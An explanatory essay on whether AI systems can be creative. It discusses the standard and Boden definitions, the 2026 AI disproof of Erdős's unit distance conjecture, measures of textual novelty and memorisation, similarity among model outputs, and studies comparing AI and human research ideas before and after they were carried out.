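# Whether AI Systems Can Be Creative: Novelty, Usefulness and Surprise, and the Objections from Agency and Initiative

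## What is being asked when we ask whether an AI system is creative

Computational creativity is a field of research between artificial intelligence, psychology, philosophy and the arts. Its researchers build programs that draw, compose, write stories or look for proofs, and ask whether the results should be called creative. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference already included creativity among the field's goals when AI research began. Whether any program has achieved it depends partly on the program and partly on what "creative" means. A proof that an AI system produced in 2026 shows how much the definition matters.

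In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement, a suitably scaled square grid, gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

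In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), nine mathematicians in all, check and simplify the proof and give their reactions to it. They explain that the points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers, and that his argument uses more and more primes within that one number system. The model's idea was to keep the primes fixed and use an endless sequence of ever larger number systems. Number theorists already knew how to build such sequences, but nobody had applied them successfully to this problem. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample but shied away from number systems of growing size, which he called "a very scary dynamic".

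Opinions differ on whether the proof is creative. Arul Shankar concludes from it that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom was also impressed, but less so after seeing the construction, which in hindsight he calls a natural, if highly non-trivial, generalisation of what Erdős did. Aschieri's newsletter essay *What Is Creativity?* reserves creative intelligence for the making of new conceptual frameworks, and so does not call the proof creative, because it connects two fields that earlier mathematicians had already connected. The disagreement is over what counts as creative rather than over the mathematics, since the proof is new and useful but does not offer a new framework.

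### Person, process and product

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) notes that people use "creative" to describe a person, a process or a product. A product may be an idea or a performance as well as an object. (Psychologists often add "press", meaning the pressure of the surroundings, to complete the "four Ps" that Rhodes proposed in 1961.) With human beings, person, process and product usually occur together. We see a fine design, assume that someone thought it up, and credit that person. With an AI system, we may see the product without understanding the process, and it may be unclear whether there is anyone to credit.

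On the product view, we can judge how creative a thing is without knowing how it was made. Most definitions in psychology start with products, and count people and processes as creative in so far as they yield creative products. One reason is practical. The psychologist Teresa Amabile argued that products are easier to assess objectively than personalities or mental processes, according to Xie (2025) in *Human Creativity and AI*, a review of the philosophical literature. Fairness also supports the product view. The Mathematical Association of America's column *AI solves an 80-year-old Erdős problem* grants that the model worked with ideas mathematicians had already explored, but remarks that a graduate student who had done the same "would now be a celebrity". If the student's proof would earn praise, it is hard to see why an identical proof from a model should not. Yet even this column bases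 its case partly on process, since it credits the model with supposing that Erdős was wrong and with persisting until a known approach worked.

On the process view, something is creative only if it came about in the right kind of way. If you found a captivating arrangement of stones on a beach, you might call it creative. If you then learned that wind and waves had put the stones there, you might still enjoy the pattern, but you would probably stop calling it creative. The philosophers Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes conclude from cases like this that judgments that seem to be only about the product also rest on an unstated assumption about the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement among philosophers that creativity needs some special kind of process, but no consensus on which kind. Not everyone shares the intuition about the stones. Rudolf Arnheim was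 willing to call trees creative, and others have said the same of evolution.

Much of the argument about AI follows this division. Xie observes that sceptics look at the programmers and the algorithms, while proponents look at the outputs. The two sides can therefore agree on the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it is creative.

### The standard definition

Novelty is not enough for creativity. If it were, a program that prints random letters would be creative, and so would someone who answers "7,363,474" when asked for the sum of 12 and 12. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1790 that there can be "original nonsense". On the usual reading, he concluded that works of artistic genius must be exemplary as well as original, although Alison Hills and Alexander Bird dispute that he meant this as a definition of creativity. The psychologist Frank Barron similarly wrote in 1955 that rare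 responses can come from ignorance, randomness or delusion.

The standard definition in psychology is that a creative product is both new and useful, though some versions replace "useful" with "valuable", "effective" or "appropriate". Abraham (2023), in *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act*, traces the earliest formulation to Morris Stein, who in 1953 described the creative work as a novel one "accepted as tenable or useful or satisfying". Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger gave the definition its standard wording in 2012: "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness." Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, called this two-criterion definition by far the most common in the field, but argued for a third criterion.

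The definition became standard through use. Abraham points out that researchers had relied on it tacitly since the 1950s, and she doubts that it represents creativity well. Her main complaint is that in a typical experiment, outside raters score a participant's ideas, and psychologists then draw conclusions about what went on in the participant's mind. Stein had warned against this, writing that the creative experience has to be kept apart from the creative product. A child who mends a tricycle bell for the first time, he wrote, may go through much the same stages as an inventor, although the mended bell only restores what was there before. Abraham proposes defining a creative idea as novel and satisfying, since a creator as well as an audience can report satisfaction.

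Her proposal is harder to apply to AI. We have some reason to believe a painter who says whether a picture satisfied her, but it is far from clear that the same sentence from a language model reflects any satisfaction. In practice, then, people who apply the standard definition to AI rely on human judges to decide what is new and what is useful. The unit distance proof does well by that measure. It settled a question that had been open for eighty years, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in the remarks by Alon and colleagues that he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*.

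### Boden's addition of surprise

A calculator that adds two long numbers no one has added before produces a new and possibly useful result, but hardly anyone would call it creative. The standard definition seems to be missing something, and one candidate is surprise. In 1962, the psychologist Jerome Bruner named "effective surprise" as the hallmark of creative work. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, later made surprise a criterion. Her three-criterion account, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas or objects that are "new, surprising, and valuable".

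Several features of Boden's account explain why it has had most influence among people who study creativity in computers. She wanted to know how creative ideas are possible, and she thought that AI supplied the vocabulary for an answer. Her central notion is the conceptual space, which consists of the elements and rules of a style or field and fixes what anyone can make within it. Tonal harmony is one such space, and the design of Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie Houses is another. A programmer can write such rules down, let a program explore or change them, and see what comes out. Boden distinguished three types of creativity by the kind of surprise each one causes. She also counted an idea as creative if it was new to whoever had it, so a program need not produce something new in human history to qualify. And she preferred to ask how creative an idea is, and in which ways, rather than whether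 it is creative at all, so even a simple program can be credited with modest achievements.

Boden defined creativity as an ability of the producer, and she was interested in surprise mainly because of the processes that give rise to it. People now tend to use her account as a checklist for outputs instead, judging whether what a system made is new, surprising and valuable. A single output that meets all three criteria is evidence of the ability, but how strong that evidence is depends on whether the system could do it again.

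### Appearing creative and being creative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two easily confused questions, modelling them on John Searle's contrast between weak AI, which behaves as if it thinks, and strong AI, which really does think. The question of weak artificial creativity is whether a computer could behave as if it were creative, by producing things that are valuable and new to it. The question of strong artificial creativity is whether a computer could really be creative, which depends on what lies behind its behaviour.

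The answer to the weak question was arguably yes long before the present systems. Harold Cohen's drawing program AARON, which he began in the 1970s, had work exhibited at the Tate, and David Cope's program EMI composed pieces in the styles of known composers, some of which record labels released. The proof of 2026 is a much stronger example of the same kind. Some researchers would let behaviour decide the strong question too, with a variant of Alan Turing's test in which a program counts as creative if observers take its work for a human being's. The obvious objection is that passing such a test shows only that the program can fool people. Boden avoided the issue in her introduction to the subject by granting, for the sake of discussion, that computers cannot really be creative, and asking whether they could at least appear to be.

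The strong question is worth asking only if one accepts some form of the process view. If creativity depends only on the product, a system that keeps producing new, useful and surprising things is creative, and no fact about how it works could show otherwise. Answering the question on the process view requires knowing something about how these systems work.

### Generative models and AI agents

Most current disputes concern generative models, which produce new text, images, music or code after training on many examples. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, starts with numerical settings that are close to random. During training it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment in a stretch of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the settings to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. After an enormous number of these steps, the model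 can continue almost any text plausibly. Many image generators learn instead to remove noise from spoiled pictures, and can then turn pure noise into a picture that fits a description. Developers usually add a further stage of training that rewards outputs that people prefer or that a checker marks correct. Training by reward can take a system beyond its examples. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is older and more specialised than these systems but shows this effect clearly. It learned first from 28.4 million moves in human games, and then from some 100 million games against earlier versions of itself, using an algorithm that favoured the winning side's moves.

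A user gives a trained model a prompt, which may be a question, an instruction or a sketch of what is wanted. The model builds its answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different results. Reasoning models first write out a long string of intermediate steps, and a general-purpose model of this kind produced the mathematics of the unit distance proof in one go. In an AI agent, software around the model gives it a goal and tools, such as a search engine or a means of running code. The model selects an action, receives the result and selects the next action, perhaps hundreds of times, until it reaches the goal or stops without reaching it. "Agent" is an engineering term here. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) uses it for any goal-directed system, whereas philosophers who say that only agents can create usually mean something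 with beliefs, desires and intentions, so calling a system an "AI agent" does not answer their objection.

### Two objections, and the order of the questions

Even when an AI system's product is novel, useful and surprising, there are two objections to calling the system creative. The first is that only an agent that acts on its own intentions can be creative. Pearson and colleagues call this the intentional agency condition, and many who defend it require those intentions to be conscious. The second is that a creator must take the initiative by starting the work and choosing its aim, whereas AI systems carry out an aim that someone else has set.

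The unit distance proof is open to the objection about initiative. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes its origin as "a straightforward query to a chatbot", and OpenAI had been running the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, contrasts this with human practice, in which curiosity leads a person to a few questions and they work for a long time to understand them.

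When judging a particular case, it helps to start with the product, which anyone can inspect, and leave anything that depends on a theory of minds until later. Someone who holds the product view needs only the first four of these questions, unless they also want to decide who gets the credit.

1. Is the product new, and to whom?
2. Is it useful or valuable in some other way, and who decides?
3. Is it surprising, and in what sense?
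4. How should the three answers combine, for instance when something is very new and barely useful?
5. Does the credit belong to the system, to the people who made it or to the person who used it?
6. Must a creator be an agent with intentions of its own, and is this system one?
7. Must a creator take the initiative, and did this system do so?

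## Testing for novelty: new to whom, and compared with what

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz invented calculus independently in the seventeenth century. Newton developed it first, but Leibniz published first, and their supporters fought over the credit for decades. We can call both men creative without settling that dispute. In Boden's terms, calculus had psychological novelty for each of them, because neither had it before he worked it out, but only one of them could claim historical novelty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who comes up with the idea that freedom is compatible with determinism. Philosophers have defended this idea for millennia, but it is new to the student and may well be creative. Psychological novelty is the more basic notion, because anything new in all of history must also be new to whoever produced it.

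In *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan asks only for psychological novelty from AI, because we ask no more of adults we call creative. It is hard to say what this standard requires of a language model.

### What is new to a trained model

An idea is new to you if you have never had it or come across it before. It seems too strict to count a language model as having come across everything in its training data, which can include much of the public internet. Very little that anyone has published would then be new to the model, even though it can reproduce only part of that data. We would not normally deny that an idea was new to someone just because it was in a book they had skimmed at school and forgotten.

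We could instead ask whether the trained model still holds the text in some recoverable form. That is closer to the human case but harder to check, because nobody can simply read text off a model's numerical settings. Asking what the model has produced before does not help much either, because its settings normally stay fixed after release and it keeps no trace of earlier conversations unless other software stores them.

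Researchers usually check whether the output appears in the training data, or in a large sample of the web if the developer keeps the data secret. This strict test is useful because a model cannot have memorised a text that was never in its data. Sometimes it is simpler to show that the output is historically new. The unit distance conjecture was still open when OpenAI's model disproved it, so the training data cannot have contained a disproof to copy, unless someone had published one that every specialist missed.

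### New and original

The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner calls a thing original if its maker did not copy it, whether or not it is new. This explains why Newton and Leibniz both deserve credit for the calculus, since whoever came second did not get it from the other. Something can also seem new to its maker without being original. In 1976 an American court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the tune of "My Sweet Lord" from the Chiffons' "He's So Fine".

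Kronfeldner's *Creativity naturalized* (2009) goes further and links originality and spontaneity to the mind's independence from social learning, experience and earlier knowledge. Kronfeldner accepts that creative acts have causes and objects only to specific kinds of causes. If originality required complete independence, no language model could be original, because everything it can do comes from training, but hardly any human artist could be either. A more workable question is whether a particular output came from a particular source.

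For AI, whether a work was copied matters more than when it first appeared. Suppose a poet writes a line that also occurs in an obscure magazine from 1974. The poet almost certainly never saw the magazine, so we treat the match as a coincidence. If a model writes the same line, the magazine may well have been in its training data, so the match is some evidence of copying. And if a model copies a story and swaps a few words, the result is not original, even though it has never appeared before.

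To tell copying from coincidence, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, asked models to write news articles about real events from before and after the end of the models' training data. The articles about earlier events shared almost twice as much text with existing web pages. Some of the overlap therefore comes from the way people write news, and much of the rest from memorisation.

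### Counting word sequences

A common measure of a text's novelty is the share of its n-grams (sequences of n words) that are absent from a reference corpus, a large collection of existing text. A 200-word poem contains 196 five-word sequences, because one starts at every word except the last four. If 147 of them are absent from the corpus, the poem scores 147/196, or 75%. A string of 200 words picked at random from a dictionary would score close to 100%.

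The score depends on the length of the sequences. Almost every word of a poem will be in the corpus, but almost no sequence of fifty words will be, so 75% means little without the score for human writing at the same length. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, made this comparison for Pythia, a family of language models with public training data. They counted in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. In text from the largest Pythia model, 93% of ten-token sequences were new, compared with 98% in human text written after the training data. Many of the long passages the model repeated were software licences and standard pieces of code. For two-token sequences, the model scored higher than the human writers, at 8% compared with 5%.

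Larger models in the family repeated more than smaller ones. This may help explain why *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) instead found that long sequences from earlier, smaller models were new more often than those in human text. Novelty scores also depend on a model's settings. When Merrill and Elazar's team halved the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, the share of ten-token sequences that were new fell from 93% to 71%.

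In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) combined results for many sequence lengths into one number, the Creativity Index. For each length L, they calculated the share of a text's words that do not belong to any sequence of L or more words found on the web, then added up the shares. Professional authors and historical figures scored 66.2% higher on average than models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4% higher than *Twilight*, so published human books can differ widely too.

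Unusual wording is not always creative. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers read passages by people and by models, and judge whether expressions in them were novel, made sense and fitted the context. Of the expressions in the top quarter for rare wording, the writers judged about 91% not creative. That figure makes rare wording look like a worse measure of creativity than it is, because the writers marked only about 7% of all expressions as novel, and rarer wording did raise the odds that they would judge an expression creative. The more serious problem is that a quarter of the creative expressions had more predictable wording than average. One of them, "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", is made of ordinary phrases, but a writer found it vivid and foreshadowing. GPT-5's description of someone praying "in a whisper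 that embarrassed the chairs" scored very high for rare wording but was not judged creative, because it did not fit its context.

### Comparing meanings

Another approach compares meanings instead of words. A separate model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is close to 1 if they mean almost the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance. "Time is a river" and "the years flow past us like water" share no two-word sequence, but their embeddings should be fairly close.

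The researcher must choose what to measure the distance from, such as the question that prompted an answer, a collection of existing texts, or other answers to the same question. Embeddings also reflect subject and format, so two advertisements for phone cases will have somewhat similar embeddings even if their ideas differ.

### How the measurements go wrong

If the corpus is too small or too old, copied text looks new. Lu and colleagues could not fairly use their web corpus for GPT-4, because the model's knowledge extended two years past the end of the corpus and its training had also included private data. So they compared GPT-4's writing with text from three other recent models, and human authors scored 30.3% higher in novel writing. But the score then measures how much GPT-4 resembles other models, which gives human authors an obvious advantage.

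Contamination can distort comparisons with human writing. Merrill and colleagues first used human documents from Pythia's validation set, which is supposed to be separate from the training data. But a quarter of these documents shared a fifty-token sequence with the training data, and 2.4% matched it from start to finish. This made human writing look less novel than the model's until the researchers switched to later text. Answers collected from people may also have been written by language models. In a small pilot reported in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues collected answers to three prompts from online workers. They suspected that most of the answers came from language models and did not use them as a human baseline.

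Counting only exact matches also makes reworded text look new. When Lu and colleagues tested novel-writing this way, human authors scored 52.2% above the models. When they also counted close paraphrases as matches, the gap grew to 102.5%. Some of what looked new in the models' writing was therefore new only in its wording. Testing whether an idea is new requires looking for paraphrases as well, and probably asking someone who knows the field.

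### The blurry JPEG

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued against the originality of language models in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (The New Yorker, 2023). He compared training a model on the web to saving a picture as a JPEG, which discards some detail to save space. In his view, the model keeps the gist of the text and loses the exact words, so "all you will ever get is an approximation". Chiang doubted that a blurred copy of unoriginal work was a good starting point for original work, even though an approximation in new words looks cleverer than a quotation.

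The blog post *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) compares training a language model to removing the water from orange juice. Training takes the randomness out of human writing, and generation puts randomness back in to get some version of the original. *Disembodied creativity in generative AI* describes a harsher comparison by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who likens a language model to an enormous look-up table that can produce only combinations of what is already in it.

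The "only combinations" objection also applies to people, who write by combining too. Every English sentence recombines existing words, and Boden counted new combinations of old ideas as one type of creativity. The unit distance proof was also such a combination. The objection holds only if the pieces are too large, as when a model strings together whole sentences from other people's essays, or if somebody else had already made the same combination.

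Langland-Hassan replies to Chiang that human artists are derivative too, and mentions Amy Winehouse's debt to Billie Holiday. He also argues that a blurred summary of the web could not solve new puzzles, whereas GPT-4 gave plausible explanations of why people in freshly written scenarios behaved oddly. This is a good argument, and the disproof of the Erdős conjecture has since made it much stronger. But he also says that "there are literally no saved bits of text" in GPT-4's memory, because training leaves only statistical relationships between words. The evidence on memorisation contradicts both this claim and Chiang's similar assumption that you will not find an exact sequence of the original.

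Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. At short intervals through each book, they gave the model fifty tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next fifty. They counted anything above 0.1% as successful extraction. That threshold is stricter than it sounds, since even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would get all fifty right only about 0.5% of the time. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, however, had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it produced nearly the whole text. The statistical relationships between words can evidently be so specific that they amount to a copy.

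Cooper and colleagues looked for memorised text in models that continue a passage, so their results do not show how often a chatbot copies when asked for a story. Aerni and colleagues tested this with ordinary requests to chatbots from 2024. Depending on the model, between 7% and 15% of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared on the web. Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, so some of these matches are stock phrases. Only about 2.5% of the outputs contained a match of 100 characters. Overlap was highest for encyclopaedia entries, at over 27%, and much lower for creative writing. Half of the stories that the models wrote from prompts on a Reddit forum had no match. The overlap figures are minimums because the web sample ended in March 2022.

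Human writers copied less. In each category that Aerni and colleagues compared, at least half of the human texts contained no match, although the average overlap for human film reviews was still above 7% because some reviewers had plagiarised. Asking the models to be creative reduced their average overlap, but they still occasionally copied a very long passage. So most of the wording in a chatbot's story will usually be uncopied, but anyone who needs to be sure has to check that story.

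### One answer and a thousand

Suppose a model is asked for a metaphor about time and compares it to a river, in words that nobody has used before. That sentence passes the corpus test. If you repeat the request a thousand times, every answer may pass, and most may still be about rivers. Schaeffer and colleagues gave this request to 15 recent models, 50 times each, and found a river in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The corpus test doesn't measure variety because it compares each output with existing text, not with other outputs.

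Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave language models and 102 people standard creativity tests, and measured both how original each answer was and how much answers differed between respondents. One test asks for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a fork or a book. The models' answers were on average slightly further in meaning from the object than the human answers were (0.711 against 0.696), so individually they looked at least as original. But the average distance between the answers of two models from different companies was only 0.459, compared with 0.738 for two people. Part of this gap comes from the form of the answers. When the researchers considered only one-word uses, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, a gap about half as large but still clear.

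Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, chose 100 real chatbot requests that had no single right answer. They collected 50 answers to each from every model and reported 25 models in detail. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

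These similarities look very high compared with the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues give for randomly paired answers. Schaeffer and colleagues object that random pairs mostly answer different requests, so they share neither subject nor format. They compared answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lower end of the range between models is therefore about what we would expect from answers with different ideas. Some of the effect remains after this correction, since the pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

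We don't know whether people would do any better on these requests, because neither team has usable human answers to them. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might choose it nearly as often. Wenger and Kenett's study is better evidence that models are more alike than people are, because it compares the two, although it tested models from around 2024 on short answers. A single model's repetitiveness is also hard to judge, because a person asked for the same metaphor fifty times would remember the earlier answers and try something else, while the model starts afresh each time. Its fifty answers are therefore more like those of fifty people with identical memories.

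Models may be becoming more similar. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, always pairing models from different companies and around the same time. The average distance between their answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the unusual uses test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. The requests were the same throughout, so their subject matter cannot explain the decline. A change in style could, especially on the uses test, where each embedding represents a whole list of uses. If newer models write longer lists in a more uniform format, the distances might shrink without the ideas becoming more alike. Patel and colleagues leave the check on response length to later work, and they took only one answer per model to each prompt.

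Different instructions can help, but it is unclear how much. When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be bold and original, and promised them $200 for the highest score, the average distance between models rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for humans. In *IDEAFix* (2026), too, better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models' solutions remained similar to one another and leaned heavily towards digital technology. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success, as measured by embeddings, when they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea then made up about 35% of the answers they could classify, down from 48%. But the effective number of different ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance.

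## Testing for usefulness: what counts as value and who judges it

We can get stranger answers from a model by asking for them, but they are not always better. This is why the standard definition of creativity requires value as well as novelty. Value means different things in different fields. A proof has value if it is correct, and more if it settles something people wanted to know. A bridge design has value if the bridge would carry its load and could be built within the budget. A poem has no comparable practical function, and we judge it by whether it is worth reading, perhaps more than once.

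The psychologist Donald MacKinnon tried to cover all such cases by saying that creative work must solve a problem or reach a recognisable goal. In his view, even a painter has a problem to solve, which is finding a fitting way to express experience. Others doubt that one idea can cover so much. Abraham reports that Boden kept value in her definition but thought no one could say how many meanings "valuable" has. Robert Weisberg would drop value altogether, because opinions of an artist can rise and fall over a century. Under the standard definition, the artist's creativity would change with those opinions, even though the paintings stay the same.

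### Does a creative thing have to be good?

Dustin Stokes objects that value explains nothing about creativity, just as knowing that a carburettor is useful doesn't explain how it works. But a condition can be part of a definition without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares "creative" with "progress", a word we use for a change only if we think the change is good.

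Cases of evil creativity are a more serious problem. In 1954 the psychologist Carl Rogers imagined one man who discovers a way of relieving pain and another who devises a subtler torture for political prisoners, and considered both creative. David Novitz denied that the torturer is creative, arguing that creation and destruction exclude each other. The philosopher Paisley Livingston, in *Explicating ‘creativity’*, replies that the torturer does create a new instrument, and that its victim may suffer terribly without being destroyed.

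Berys Gaut keeps a weaker value condition, which is that a creative thing must be good of its kind. A new rack can be good as an instrument of torture without being a good thing to have in the world. Livingston instead counts something as creative if it is an original and effective means to an end, whether the end is good, bad or pointless. Some early aircraft produced enough lift to leave the ground but crashed because their pilots could not steer them. He argues that we call them creative failures because part of the design worked. A new chess opening that nearly always loses has no part that works, so he would not call it creative.

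Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reject even these weaker conditions. They describe an elaborate torture device that kills its victims before they have suffered much. It is bad as a torture device and doesn't benefit its inventor, but they think it may still be creative if it is new and came about in the right way. They also cite Nikola Tesla's plan for a camera that would photograph thoughts on the retina. The plan rested on false assumptions and led nowhere.

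The philosopher Lindsay Brainard, in *What is Creativity?*, answers that Tesla did gain something, because he came to understand what would be possible if his assumptions were true. In her view, creativity always has this kind of value because the creator always learns something. This preserves the value condition, but the value is then a benefit to the creator and may not show in the product.

These views differ on whether a flawed AI output is creative. Suppose a model asked to design a folding bicycle produces a frame that folds smaller than any on the market but cracks under a rider's weight. Gaut could not call it creative as a bicycle, because it is a bad bicycle, although the hinge may be good as a hinge. For Livingston, the design is a creative failure, like the aircraft that took off and crashed. Hills and Bird could call the whole frame creative despite the crack, but only if it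 came from something like imagination, which critics of AI doubt. Brainard would ask whether the system came to understand anything while designing it.

Hills and Bird drop the value condition, but they can still exclude a string of random letters because of how it came about. Someone who holds the product view disregards the process, and so needs the value condition to exclude such a string.

Livingston's condition is probably the easiest to apply to AI, because the user's request usually supplies the purpose. Under this condition, a court case invented by a chatbot is not a creative answer to a lawyer who needs a precedent, though the same invention might suit a short story. But his full definition also requires someone who uses the means intentionally, so a person who borrows only the part about effectiveness does not adopt his whole view.

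### Checking, trying out and asking experts

In mathematics and programming, a mechanical check can settle part of the question. To check a proof, someone writes the theorem and every step in a language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows by the permitted rules. Tests of computer code are weaker, because code can pass them all and still fail on a case the tests left out. Neither check shows that the result is worth having. Lean would accept a new but needlessly long proof that 2 + 2 = 4. It would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem if someone had made a mistake in writing down the statement.

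We can test a design or a treatment by seeing how it performs in use. The tester chooses a measure, such as the load a beam carries or the share of patients who recover, and compares the new thing with an existing one under the same conditions. This gives the most direct evidence of usefulness, but it is often slow and expensive. It also tests the execution along with the idea, so an effective drug can appear ineffective if the dose is wrong.

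*HindSight* (2026) describes an easier way to judge the usefulness of AI-generated research ideas. An idea scores high if it closely matches later papers that had a high impact. An idea that matches no later paper scores zero, so the method undervalues good ideas that nobody has tried.

Poems and pictures can't be tested this way, so researchers ask people to judge them. The best-known procedure is the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. The organiser recruits judges who know the field, such as published poets for a set of poems. Each judge rates all the works alone, in a different random order, and without being given a definition of creativity. The judges compare the works with one another rather than with the masterpieces of the field. They usually rate other qualities too, such as technical skill, so that the organiser can check whether the creativity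 ratings just reflect those qualities. If the judges agree well enough, the average of their creativity ratings for each work becomes its score.

A panel of judges can meet the usual standard of agreement even when its members agree only weakly with one another. Researchers often ask for a reliability coefficient, Cronbach's alpha, of at least 0.7, and ten judges reach 0.71 even if the average correlation between two judges' ratings is only 0.2. Judges may also agree because they share a prejudice. Anthony Brandt, whose criticisms Abraham reports, points out that experts' verdicts can be biased and can change over time. Abraham adds that the raters in creativity laboratories are often not experts. The scores are also relative, so a poem that does well among schoolchildren's poems might come last among prizewinners.

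Amabile's judges rate creativity as a whole, which mixes novelty with value. To separate them, researchers have to ask about each.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Research ideas make a good test case because experts can rate them and someone can then find out whether they work. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of human language by computer. Each proposed one new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as social bias or factual accuracy. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. It generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, discarded near-duplicates, and ranked the roughly 200 that remained.

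A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide whether it came from a human or the AI, and the first author checked that the human ideas kept their full content. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. Then 79 reviewers wrote 298 blind reviews of 49 human ideas, the 49 ideas the agent ranked highest, and 49 that the first author picked from the agent's output.

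The agent's top ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty on a scale from 1 to 10, against 4.84 for the human ideas. The difference was statistically significant whether the researchers treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The human ideas scored higher on feasibility (6.61 against 6.34) and lower on expected effectiveness (5.13 against 5.47), but both gaps could be due to chance.

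The humans were probably not at their best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and the writers on average ranked their idea only in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also hardly agreed. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Overall scores barely correlated with feasibility, so reviewers seem to have rewarded exciting ideas without worrying much about whether anyone could carry them out.

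Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, therefore paid 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from among them, without learning whether it came from an AI or a human. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers wrote 181 blind reviews of the results.

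| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between one and two points on all four measures, significantly more than the human ideas, which lost much only on the overall score. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects these leads could be due to chance. Most of the leads become significant if each review counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent evidence.

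Reviewers who saw only the ideas had often assumed that the method would work. With results in hand, the second group of reviewers could see that a method hardly improved on a simpler one or cost too much to run. Six of the AI ideas had originally included studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring, but leaving these six out did not change the conclusion. The novelty ratings of the AI ideas fell by a full point, which is odd because carrying out an idea doesn't change how original it is. Perhaps the second group knew of more earlier work, or perhaps reviewers find an idea less original once it has disappointed them.

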